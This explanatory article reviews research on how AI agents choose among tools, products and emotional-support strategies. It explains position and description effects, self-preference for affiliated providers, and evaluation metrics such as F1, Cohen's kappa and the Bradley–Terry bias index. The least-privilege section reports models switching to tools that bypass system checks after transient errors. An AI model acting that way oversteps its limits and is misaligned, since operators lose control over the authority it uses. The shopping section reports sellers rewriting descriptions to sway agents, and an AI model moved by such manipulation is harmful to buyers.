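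Blankenstein and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models ranging from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The larger models had a lower combined index, with a marked drop at 32 billion. They reported only the combined index for this comparison, so we can't tell whether larger models had weaker preferences for particular tools or depended less on list order. The largest model had a low position index, so reduced dependence on list order may well explain much of the improvement.

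The researchers noticed that groups with a high tool index usually had a low position index, and vice versa. They suggest that models choose by position when no tool stands out. This is plausible, but arithmetic explains part of the pattern, because an agent that picks the same tool in every rotation must spread its choices evenly across positions.

Both indices also pool the 100 queries in a group, so an agent that sent every query about Paris to one service and every query about Rome to another could look perfectly balanced.

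### What the preferences depend on

To find out what drives the choices, Blankenstein and colleagues replaced the tools' names, descriptions and parameter descriptions (which explain the inputs a tool needs) with random characters, or swapped them between tools. They then measured how far each model's choices moved from its original ones. For Gemini, scrambling all the text had the largest effect. Scrambling descriptions and parameters together moved its choices by 0.45, scrambling only the favourite tool's description moved them by 0.42, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved them by 0.34. Changing names alone had smaller and less consistent effects.

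The averages hide large differences between groups. Swapping the two descriptions reversed the tools' popularity in one group but changed almost nothing in another. Gemini became less neutral when the descriptions and parameters were gibberish, with its average distance from equal shares rising to about 0.42 or 0.43.

A tool's description is the agent's main evidence of what the tool does, so choosing by description isn't obviously a mistake. An agent may be right to prefer a tool with a clear description over one with a vague description. A strong preference among tools whose descriptions are all gibberish is harder to defend.

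The researchers also looked for features that predict a tool's popularity, and they say the strongest is the similarity between the query and the description. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from scrambling. They had only 50 tools. Of the 21 correlations they report for three models, two pass the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about one. Their regressions explained less than 40% of the variation for every model.

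Training can also change a model's preferences. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text that constantly mentioned one language-identification service. The service's share of choices rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, and ended at 12.8%. This was still below an equal share of 20%, so the exposure only partly corrected the model's existing skew against the service.

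A second training experiment shows that models can keep using a clue they learned in training after it stops being informative, and so prefer one of two equally good options. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, trained three small models to pick the better of two products labelled with made-up shop names. In one version, the same shop's name was on the better product in 80% of pairs. When the models later chose between equally good products, they picked that shop's product 70 to 75% of the time, compared with about half before training. They picked it 25 to 29% of the time when the name had been on the better product in only 20% of training pairs.

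### Filtering first, then drawing at random

Blankenstein and colleagues propose a remedy in which a small model, Qwen3-14B, lists the tools that can do the job and a program picks one at random. With GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced the tool index from 0.338 to 0.108 and the position index from 0.422 to 0.079, so the combined index fell from 0.380 to 0.094.

How well this remedy works depends on the filter that selects suitable tools before the random draw. In a test of 1,000 queries with eight candidate tools each, 99.6% of the tools the filter kept were suitable, but it missed 11% of the suitable ones. If a filter keeps missing the same provider, the random draw cannot help that provider. And if the tools differ in quality, the random draw sends some users to a worse one.

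Simpler adjustments reduced the bias less. Raising GPT-3.5-turbo's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, from 0 to 2 lowered the combined index only from 0.350 to 0.285. Rewording the system prompt changed which tools the model favoured but did not remove the skew.

### Who pays for a preference between equals

An agent that always calls the same one of five identical services doesn't harm its user, and its consistency can help, since a developer can test one service thoroughly instead of five. If it always picks the first service listed, it is relying on an irrelevant feature, but it has to break the tie somehow. Choosing by list order becomes a problem when someone can buy the top place or when the options are no longer equal.

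The providers have more reason to complain, because they commonly earn money per call on such marketplaces. A service with a tenth of its rival's calls earns roughly a tenth as much at the same price. Whether this counts as a bias therefore depends on whether the stated standard covers fairness to providers. A user might reasonably leave that out, but a marketplace operator would find the omission harder to justify.

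Treating the tools as equally good is also a strong assumption. Blankenstein and colleagues matched tools on what they do, but the tools could still differ in speed, price and reliability. The tool index doesn't distinguish a skew towards the fastest service, which would help users, from a skew towards the slowest, which would hurt them. One weather service remained underused even after the random draw, and the researchers suspect that the model had trouble calling it correctly, which would make it a worse choice for that model.

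Agents may not look for such differences either. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) asked assistants to install research software. Most copies of the software carried signatures, component lists or other evidence of origin, but the assistants opened such evidence before installing in only 9 of 1,920 trials. The assistants weren't choosing between packages in these trials, but an agent that never opens the evidence can't use it to tell two packages apart.

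Song and colleagues tested whether agents' preferences between equally good options persist when one option is worse. Twelve agents searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers paired results that met the same requirements but came from different sites, rotated each list and compared the two results at the same position. Every agent favoured some sites and avoided others. The researchers then looked at pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, agents that chose exactly one of the two took the worse one a median of 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, they took the worse one 2% of the time.

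The site's name accounts for part of the preference. When the researchers swapped the site labels but left the text unchanged, agents chose the same item more often under a favoured label, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points. In the shopping tests, some agents assumed that a favoured retailer would be cheap when the listing gave no price. Adding the same suitable price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. So an agent may guess at missing details and prefer one of two options that the experimenter considers equal.

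### Shopping and coding agents

When options can't be made equal, researchers can still assign their positions and other features at random. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed shopping agents eight products in two rows of four and randomised positions, prices, ratings and badges. They then gave each product j a score Uⱼ that adds up the effects of these features, with

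P(choose j) = e^(Uⱼ) / Σₖ e^(Uₖ).

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, and each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of price subtracted 1.623. A product moved from the bottom row to the top could therefore cost e^(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1, times as much and keep the same chance of selection, so the preference for the top row can cost the buyer money.

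All three models in the main experiment favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced these preferences. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a position effect measured in one version may not hold in the next.

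Sellers can exploit such tendencies. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the shopping agent, although most individual rewrites made no significant difference.

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour cloud services from companies linked to their developers when writing code. Each of the 20 scenarios allowed several comparable services, and the prompts that listed the options rotated their order. Any model might favour popular services, so the researchers compared each affiliated model's share of choices for its company's services with the share from three unaffiliated models, rather than with an equal split. Six of ten affiliated models showed a significant excess when writing code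 directly, up to 18.8 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The excess reached 39.2 points when that model worked as an agent and built a ten-file project.

That choice can affect later ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, it also chose Google services 90.3% of the time in later files for unrelated tasks, which could make switching providers expensive. Catal and colleagues caution that the services differ somewhat in maturity and function, and they don't claim that the favoured ones are worse.

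The evidence on code libraries is weaker. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) found no controlled experiment on what makes coding agents import a library or write the code themselves, and set out a plan for one. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) found that eight older models often used NumPy, a popular numerical library, when the reference solution did not, in up to 45% of tasks. But a solution that differs from the reference can still be good.

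Newer models also show strong preferences. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, Amplifying's survey of the tools that Anthropic's Claude Fable picks when coding, found that the model picked Stripe every time it chose a payment service. Because the options weren't matched for quality, we can't tell whether that reflects a bias or Stripe's merits. In 13 of 20 categories, the model's most common pick changed with the project's other technology, so many of its choices depended on the project.

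### When one option is better by rule

Even when several tools can do a job, a rule may rank them. Under the security principle of least privilege, an agent should use no more authority than the task needs. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested eight models on 544 scenarios built around this principle. In one, the agent has to change an employee's manager, and any of six tools can do it. Three go through the normal personnel system, and three more powerful ones bypass its checks, for instance by writing directly to the database.

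Equal shares would be a poor reference here, because an agent that divided its choices evenly among the three standard tools would be behaving correctly but would still be 0.5 away from equal shares. The models began with a powerful tool in at most 12.9% of scenarios, compared with half for random choice.

Models mostly used powerful tools too early after errors, so a test without failures would have missed most of these cases. In one condition, the first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary fault, but a second call would have worked. Models then used a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones in between 1.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 63.4% (Qwen3-30B-A3B) of scenarios. When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-30B-A3B used a powerful tool in only 6.1% of scenarios.

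Parkinson and colleagues then added each tool's privilege to its description, for example "administer, cost 8/10". They compared this with an instruction to prefer the least privilege and retry failed tools, with both together, and with irrelevant labels that gave response times. Qwen3.5-397B showed the largest drop from the privilege labels alone:

| Information given to Qwen3.5-397B | Powerful tool before all standard ones | Any powerful tool | Completed without one |
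|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The privilege labels halved the first figure but barely changed the others. In one scenario without labels, the agent went straight to a powerful tool after an error. With labels, it tried all three standard tools once and then used the same powerful one, so the labels mainly changed the order in which it tried the tools. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, which worked.

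These labels were also unusually good, since their costs perfectly separated standard tools from powerful ones in every scenario. In a smaller test on two of the models, most of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random values.

A lower rate of powerful-tool use can also mean that the agent failed to complete the task. Labels cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 12.9% to 3.9%, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 82.0% to 45.2%, because it often responded to errors by calling tools that did not exist. Without any added information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of tasks, mostly because it stopped after the temporary errors and reported them. Stopping this way counts as a failure in the completion figures, but an operator worried about misuse of authority might prefer it to a completed task.

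## Using expert-labelled strategies as the standard

Few situations have a rule like least privilege, which ranks the options when an agent chooses tools. In conversation, evaluators usually rely on people. Someone records a strategy for each turn, and evaluators judge the agent's choice against this *gold label*. The label's authority depends on who chose it and what they were trying to do.

### How ESConv got its labels

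Much of the research on emotional-support agents takes its gold labels from ESConv, the dataset that supplied the human shares used earlier. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of the field, found that ESConv had 330 citations by June 2025.

Liu and colleagues built ESConv by pairing crowd workers who had a problem to talk about with others trained as supporters. The training had eleven short lessons with quizzes, one for each of the three stages and eight strategies, and only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed. At each turn, the supporter picked a strategy from the list, then wrote a message using it. Other supporters later reviewed 17.1% of the labels, and the researchers corrected 139, about 1% of the total.

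An ESConv label therefore records what one trained layperson decided to do. Reviewers looked for labels that misdescribed the message, but nobody tested whether a different strategy would have helped more. The conversations seem to have gone well, since the seekers' average distress fell from 4.04 to 2.14 on a five-point scale. But the study had no comparison group, and conversations averaged about 30 messages, so we can't tell which messages helped. The quality filter also favoured conversations in which distress fell by at least a point, so the dataset has few examples of strategies that failed.

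*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), a study of simulated counselling, points out that ESConv's supporters were peers, who often talk about their own experiences, whereas professional norms discourage this. Self-disclosure is the gold label for 9.4% of supporter messages. An AI agent has never been divorced or lost a job, so it is arguably right to avoid self-disclosure, but doing so will lower its score.

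The list of stages, like the omission of "challenging", reflects what beginners can do safely. In the original theory, the middle stage is "insight", in which the helper leads people to a new understanding of themselves. Liu and colleagues replaced it with comforting, so a skilled agent that led people to insight would have no suitable label to match.

### Scoring choices with F1

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of turns in which the agent picks the gold label. The agent that always reassured showed how such a count can mislead, so researchers often use *F1* instead. For each strategy, *precision* is the share of the agent's uses that match the gold label, and *recall* is the share of the turns with that gold label in which the agent used the strategy. F1 combines the two:

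F1ᵢ = 2 × precisionᵢ × recallᵢ / (precisionᵢ + recallᵢ).

*Macro F1* is the plain average over the K strategies, and *weighted F1* counts each strategy in proportion to its nᵢ gold labels among the N turns:

macro F1 = (1/K) Σ F1ᵢ

weighted F1 = Σ (nᵢ/N) F1ᵢ.

Of the 100 hypothetical turns described at the start, 60 called for reassurance, 20 for a question and 20 for a suggestion. An agent that always reassures has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1 for reassurance, which gives an F1 of 0.75. Its F1 for each of the other two strategies is 0.

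| | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (always fits) | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agent B (same shares, ignores the situation) | 44% | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Agent that always reassures | 60% | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Only macro F1 puts the agent that always reassures in last place. But it gives equal weight to a strategy with ten gold labels and one with a thousand, so a few odd turns can change the score.

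Kang and colleagues use macro F1 as their overall measure of proficiency. They also derive preference scores from the same labels, using a method explained in the next section. On their full sample of turns, GPT-4 had a weighted F1 of 17.5 out of 100, ChatGPT 15.7 and LLaMA2-70B 15.4, compared with 13.0 for random choice. These scores are very poor if the labels are the only right answers.

### Does following the label help?

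Kang and colleagues tested whether the gold strategy leads to better replies. They had two models from 2023 write replies using no strategy, a random strategy, a strategy the model chose, or the gold strategy. Three crowd workers rated each of 100 samples from 1 to 5 for how satisfied the seeker would be.

| Strategy the model used | ChatGPT | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.94 | 3.80 |
| Random | 3.92 | 3.87 |
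| The model's own choice | 4.00 | 3.89 |
| Gold label | 4.06 | 4.02 |

The gold strategy scored highest for both models, but it beat a random one by only 0.14 and 0.15 points. If scores varied between replies with a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between two averages of 100 replies would have a standard error of about 0.11, so chance could produce a gap of this size in either model alone. A random strategy also barely lowered ChatGPT's average, which suggests that most strategies are acceptable in most turns if the model carries them out well.

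The effect on bad replies was larger. When ChatGPT chose its own strategy, 16.7% of replies scored below 3, compared with 3.8% when it used the gold one. If each condition had 100 independent replies, the 95% interval for this drop would run from about 5 to 21 percentage points. The average rose by only 0.06 in the same comparison, which is odd. Perhaps the gold strategy prevented some bad replies but made some good ones slightly worse, or the two results come from different rounds of rating.

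These results support the claim that a trained person's choice of strategy carries useful information that these models lacked. They don't show that the gold strategy was the best one available, because the researchers compared it only with random strategies and the model's own, not with other sensible choices. Another limitation is that the raters were reading about someone else's distress.

In an earlier test by Liu and colleagues, people talked directly to two versions of BlenderBot, a small chatbot from 2020, that had been trained on ESConv. One had learned when to use each strategy, while the other drew strategies at random in ESConv's overall proportions. In 100 comparisons, participants preferred the first by 56 to 36, with the rest ties. Since the two models used the strategies in similar proportions, this is good evidence that timing matters. For comforting alone, the result was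 47 to 39, which could easily be chance.

### When several strategies are right

The main objection to gold labels is that a turn may have several good answers, as in the earlier failed exam example, but the dataset records only one.

Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, found that supporters used two or more strategies in 17.7% of ESConv's 15,325 supporter turns. They scored models on whether they reproduced the whole sequence of strategies in a turn, and GPT-5 did so in 0.67% of turns. A reply that contains the recorded strategy plus one other gets no credit under this rule, so the figure is weak evidence about whether GPT-5 chose badly.

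*Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured both how often models matched the recorded strategy sequence and how good their replies were. Six raters with a background in psychology scored replies to 25 conversations from 1 to 7. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.60, GPT-4o 5.28 and the original human supporters 4.42. A small model trained to plan its strategies had the lowest average, 3.80, although it matched the recorded sequence most often (19.1% of the time, against 9.3% for GPT-4o and 4.1% for DeepSeek-R1).

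Bai and colleagues conclude that a conversation may have several valid strategy sequences. This is very likely true, but their ratings are weak evidence for it. The raters said they favoured long, comprehensive replies, and the small model wrote short ones. The model may have picked suitable strategies but expressed them badly.

### Asking several people

An obvious remedy is to have several people label each turn independently. Evaluators can then measure how far they agree, commonly with Cohen's kappa,

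κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate that chance would produce. If two counsellors pick the same strategy in 60% of turns and would coincide in 20% by chance, κ is 0.5.

A low κ can mean that the categories are vague or that the right choice is debatable. Evaluators can tell these apart by asking annotators separately which strategy a message uses and which strategy should come next. Two annotators might agree that a message is a question but disagree about whether asking it was wise, so high agreement about which strategy a message uses is not evidence that the gold label is the right choice.

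*How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* reports a pathology study in which 24 experts reached consensus on 141 of 180 questions, leaving 39 without a consensus answer. When language models answered the same questions under five different prompts, each model gave consistent answers on 83 to 100% of them. Asking one model repeatedly is therefore a poor substitute for a panel, because it can make an open question look settled.

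When annotators disagree, evaluators can use the share who chose each strategy as a *soft label* instead of forcing a single answer. If three of five counsellors would ask a question and two would reassure, an agent might score 0.6 for asking a question and 0.4 for reassuring. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes a related method in medical education, the script concordance test. Students judge how new information affects a possible diagnosis or treatment, and their scores depend on how well their answers match those of an expert panel, taking into account the variation among the experts' answers.

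Soft labels are noisy when the panel is small. With two annotators, a strategy's share can only be 0, ½ or 1. In *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used about 17,000 replies from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Each reply had been annotated by two to four experts. The researchers trained a support model's preferences on majority votes, soft labels, or soft labels adjusted by a statistical model. Raters gave the resulting replies 2.60, 2.57 and 2.64 out of 5 respectively, compared with 2.60 for the model without this training. The adjustment may have helped slightly, but plain soft labels were no better than majority votes here.

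Scoring by accuracy also rewards an agent for always choosing the strategy most experts prefer, even when that preference is mild. Suppose that in every turn 60% of experts would reassure and 40% would ask a question, and that the gold label comes from one expert picked at random. An agent that always reassures matches 60% of the labels, while one that copies the experts' 60/40 split matches only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). The soft-label score above has the same flaw, so evaluators who care about variety should collect repeated answers from the agent and compare its whole distribution of strategies with the experts'.

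This may help explain why ordinary training on single labels increased both accuracy and preference bias in Zhou and colleagues' models.

### Sets of acceptable strategies

Another approach is to ask annotators to mark every strategy they would accept in a turn, and to count the agent's choice as correct if it is one of them. Suppose an agent reassures in all ten of the turns below.

| Turns | Gold label | Also acceptable | Matches the label | In the acceptable set |
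|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Reassurance | Question, reflection of feelings | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Question | Reassurance, restatement | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | Reflection of feelings | Reassurance, restatement | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Suggestion | Information, question | 0 | 0 |
| All 10 | | | 40% | 80% |

The agent seems to make six mistakes when its choices are compared with the single label. Four of those choices fall within the sets of acceptable options, so they show a preference, and only two are mistakes. An evaluator looking for harm would start with those two cases, in which people wanted practical help and got encouragement.

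The 80% still doesn't show that the agent adapts its strategy to the person. Its habit of reassuring would match the gold labels just as often by chance, so κ is 0, and it scores well on the acceptable sets only because reassurance is so often in them. Larger sets also raise the score that random choice would get. Each set here contains three of the eight strategies, so random choice would average 37.5%. With six strategies in each set, it would average 75%, and 80% would be unimpressive. A score on acceptable sets should therefore appear alongside the score for random choice.

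*Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* makes this comparison in medicine, testing language models against the St. Gallen 2025 expert panel on early breast cancer. The models agreed with the panel's first choice on 54 to 64% of questions. Agreement within the top two choices was 77 to 89%, excluding questions with only two options. Some of this increase is automatic, since counting two choices instead of one also raises the chance that a random guess among four options agrees from 25% to 50%, but many of the apparent errors were evidently near misses.

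A second study of questions from the St. Gallen conference, *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation*, found similar agreement with the experts, 60 to 64%. The models it tested mostly gave the same answers when asked again, so an evaluator could reasonably look for stable preferences behind the disagreement.

### Who should do the labelling

People who rate a conversation by how helpful it feels may miss which strategy the agent is using. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 respond to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. They distinguished soothing the person, reframing the situation, and endorsing the person's own account of it. A reply that agrees that a friend who cancelled dinner is selfish endorses the person's account, but it can sound as warm as a reply that only acknowledges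 the hurt.

Two clinically trained annotators labelled 60 of the responses, and 94 members of the public labelled a pool that included those 60, with about three people per response. The lay majority identified 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both experts had marked (60%, 95% interval 42 to 75%), as well as 86% of the soothing and 67% of the reframing.

These errors could easily go unnoticed in an overall count. When both experts saw no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. Suppose that 30% of an agent's replies endorse the user's account. Lay raters would correctly flag 18% of all replies and wrongly flag another 10%. The total of 28% would be close to the true rate, even though more than a third of the flags would be wrong.

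The model endorsed more and reframed less when asked to act as a close friend than when asked to act as a therapist. Lay raters found the two versions about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, so their overall ratings did not reveal the difference either. The crowd ratings in the gold-strategy experiment may also have missed such differences.

Labels for moves like endorsement should therefore come from people with relevant training, though users are still the best source on whether a reply felt comforting or intrusive. Two experts aren't enough for this labelling. Chi and colleagues' annotators agreed well on soothing (κ = 0.80) but much less on endorsement (κ = 0.40, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.64). The 30 cases were those on which both experts agreed, so they were probably the clearer ones.

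Two language models that applied the same criteria agreed fairly well with the experts' average on endorsement (κ = 0.63 and 0.65). Averaging removes some of each expert's quirks, so this doesn't mean the models were better labellers than the experts. But it suggests a model could label thousands of replies once experts have checked it on a sample. The study did not measure whether endorsement harms anyone, and sometimes a user's account is correct.

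### What a deviation costs

Even when an expert label is perfect, comparing an answer with it shows only whether the two match, and some mismatches matter far more than others. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* graded mismatches by whether they raised a safety concern. Of 160 chatbot answers, 92 matched the majority expert answer, an accuracy of 57.5%, which counts all 68 mismatches equally. The researchers judged that 49 of those mismatches raised a safety concern and 19 did not.

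Ideally an evaluator would know the value U(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. The cost of a choice is then the difference from the best one:

cost = U(s, best action) − U(s, chosen action).

Suppose three options are always worth 10, 9.8 and 4 points. One agent picks the second option 30% of the time and otherwise the first, so it is 70% accurate and loses 0.06 points per decision on average. Another picks the third option 5% of the time and otherwise the first. It is 95% accurate but loses 0.3 points per decision, five times as much as the first agent.

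In some games, a solver can compute these values from the rules, as in the poker study described in a later section. A solver needs no panel of experts, and it shows when two moves are equally good. But its results still depend on assumptions, especially about how the opponent plays, and it can't be used where nobody can write down the rules, as in a conversation with a grieving person.

For conversations, the nearest equivalent is the randomised test of harm suggested earlier, which measures how distressed people are after different strategies. The test is slow and raises ethical problems when people are in serious distress, so several groups simulate the conversation instead.

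Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, compare alternative strategies at the same turn. One model scores the eight options, another writes a reply with the strategy under test, and a third plays the person seeking help. The program continues the conversation for several turns, and a further model scores the supporter's replies for empathy (E), information (I), human-likeness (H) and strategy (S), giving the reward

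R = (E + I + H + αS) / 10 + b,

where α sets the weight of strategy and b shifts the scale so that weak replies get a negative score. The program averages the reward back into the branch it came from and gives more attention to promising or little-explored branches. After many rounds, each strategy it has tried at a turn has an estimated value.

Zhao and colleagues used 100 original dialogues to produce 423 with high-scoring and low-scoring alternative replies. Human evaluators compared 100 pairs and judged the strategy in the high-scoring reply better in 61% of cases and worse in 15%. The researchers then trained LLaMA-3.1-8B in two ways. Training on single recommended replies raised its macro F1 from 29.8 to 31.3 but more than doubled its preference bias. Training on the pairs raised macro F1 to 34.5 and left the bias slightly below its original level. Learning which replies are worse seems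 to have improved the model without increasing its bias, at least on this test.

The estimated values still come from a language model judging a simulated conversation. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026), which uses a similar search, proves that the chance of ranking two strategies in the wrong order falls exponentially as the search gathers more simulated continuations. This addresses random error in the search, but if the simulated seeker responds better to advice than real people do, more simulation will only make the search more likely to produce the wrong ranking.

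Zhu and colleagues' results are one reason for this concern. They had GPT-5 play the seeker and judge whether the seeker's distress had eased enough within ten turns. No conversation succeeded with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 or a large Qwen model as the supporter, while the best version of a small fine-tuned model succeeded in 40%. This is hard to reconcile with Bai and colleagues' finding that raters preferred DeepSeek-R1's replies to those of human supporters. When Zhu and colleagues asked three people to rank conversations from their fine-tuned models, the version with 40% success came second to one with 35%.

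## The Bradley–Terry preference index

Macro F1 falls when an agent misses gold labels, but it doesn't show whether the misses favour a particular strategy. Kang and colleagues proposed the preference bias index B to measure this, and later studies of support agents, therapy agents and trained dialogue planners have adopted it. The index treats every wrong choice as a game that the chosen strategy won against the gold one, then ranks the strategies from these results, much as chess ratings rank players.

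### From wrong choices to scores

The data come from a confusion table. Let wᵢⱼ be the number of turns in which the agent picked strategy i when the gold label was j, so that strategy i "beat" strategy j wᵢⱼ times. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952, gives each strategy a positive score p and assumes that

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

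In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that strategy i beats strategy j is the logistic function of ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ, where pᵢ and pⱼ are the strategies' scores. A strategy with twice another's score should win two thirds of the games between them.

The best-fitting scores are those that make the observed games most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-probability to zero gives one condition for each strategy:

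Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ) pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The left side is the number of games strategy i won, and the right side is the number the model expects it to win. In general there is no direct solution, so programs approach it by repetition. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the condition into the update

pᵢ ← [Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)] / [Σⱼ wⱼᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)].

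In simulated tournaments with 1,000 players, this took 12 rounds on average to converge, compared with 1,270 for Zermelo's older update.

Kang and colleagues start every score at 1 and run 20 rounds. Only the ratios between scores matter, so they finally rescale the scores to average 1, and a score above 1 marks a favoured strategy. With K strategies, the index is the standard deviation of the scores:

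B = √( Σᵢ (pᵢ − 1)² / K ).

### A table worked by hand

Suppose an agent takes 100 turns and picks the gold strategy in 72 of them.

| Gold label | Turns | Agent reassures | Agent asks | Agent suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 40 | 34 | 4 | 2 |
| Question | 30 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Suggestion | 30 | 8 | 4 | 18 |

Reassurance beat questions 8 to 4 and suggestions 8 to 2, and questions beat suggestions 4 to 2. Scores in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 fit all three results exactly. Rescaled to average 1, they are 1.71, 0.86 and 0.43, so

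B = √( (0.71² + 0.14² + 0.57²) / 3 ) = 0.53.

The update is needed because most tables don't fit so neatly. In this example, its first step raises the score for reassurance from 1 to (8 × ½ + 8 × ½) / (4 × ½ + 2 × ½) = 2.67. With that new value, the score for questions becomes 1.54, and then the score for suggestions becomes 0.71. After rescaling, the scores from this first round are 1.63, 0.94 and 0.43, which are already close to the answer.

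Newman updates one score at a time and proves that this converges whenever a solution exists. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) shows that the same formula may fail to converge if a program updates all the scores at once. For example, if there are only two strategies and one beats the other 3 to 1, the ratio of their scores should be 3, but simultaneous updates make it alternate between 1 and 9 forever. After 20 rounds the ratio is back at 1, and B is 0. In this case, including the agent's correct choices in the sums damps the swings, so the scores converge.

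Those correct choices have no effect on the final scores, since they add equally to both sides of the condition above. If the agent in the table had made the same 28 mistakes in 10,000 turns, B would still be 0.53. The index therefore measures how lopsided an agent's mistakes are, regardless of how many it makes, which is strange for a measure of bias. Unlike in a chess tournament, where the organisers decide who plays whom, a game here takes place only when the agent errs, and a strategy gets no credit for the turns in which the agent rightly chose it.

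### An agent that guesses can score zero

Kang and colleagues don't discuss which agents would score zero, but it follows from the formula that B is 0 whenever each strategy beats every other strategy as often as it loses to it. Agent B from the opening example meets this condition. It reassured in 12 turns that called for a question and asked a question in 12 that called for reassurance, and the other pairs balance in the same way. It therefore gets a perfect score of 0, even though it ignored what the person had written and reassured in 60% of turns.

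More generally, suppose an agent ignores the situation and picks strategy i with probability qᵢ. If nⱼ turns have gold label j, then on average wᵢⱼ = qᵢnⱼ, and

wᵢⱼ / wⱼᵢ = (qᵢ/nᵢ) / (qⱼ/nⱼ).

The scores are therefore proportional to qᵢ/nᵢ, the agent's rate of using a strategy divided by how often that strategy is the gold label. An agent that guesses strategies at the same rates as the gold labels gets equal scores and a B of 0, so the label frequencies are an implicit reference distribution for B.

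An agent that picks all strategies equally often does worse, because its scores are proportional to 1/nᵢ and so are high for rare labels. In Kang and colleagues' test sets, the gold labels are 12.8% questions, 9.4% restatement, 12.7% reflection of feelings, 17.2% self-disclosure, 18.2% reassurance, 15.3% suggestions, 11.7% information and 2.6% "others". With these proportions, the agent gets a score of 3.37 for "others" and a B of about 0.91, nearly twice the 0.47 that Kang and colleagues report for LLaMA2-70B. Without the "others" category, its B would be 0.22.

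The researchers had deliberately kept "others" rare because it reveals little about emotional support. In their earlier sample of 4,833 turns, the category made up 5.2% of labels. A model choosing uniformly among the eight strategies would score 0.47 on that sample, and LLaMA2-70B's published scores also give 0.47. A small change in the label mix can therefore determine whether a model appears less biased than uniform choice.

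The ratio qᵢ/nᵢ also closely approximates the published scores of real models. The table compares the scores for that sample with the ratio of each model's share to the human supporters' share, rescaled to average 1.

| | GPT-4: published score | GPT-4: ratio of shares | LLaMA2-70B: published score | LLaMA2-70B: ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.50 | 1.23 |
| Restatement | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
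| Reflection of feelings | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Reassurance | 4.26 | 4.26 | 1.88 | 1.87 |
| Suggestions | 1.83 | 1.64 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Information | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Others | 0.28 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 0.94 |
| B | 1.35 | 1.34 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

For ChatGPT, the ratio gives a B of 1.30 and the published scores give 1.38. So for these models the index added little to a comparison of overall shares, even though it is computed from a full confusion table. The ratio should approximate B less well as agents become more accurate, because their mistakes are then a small and possibly unusual part of their choices.

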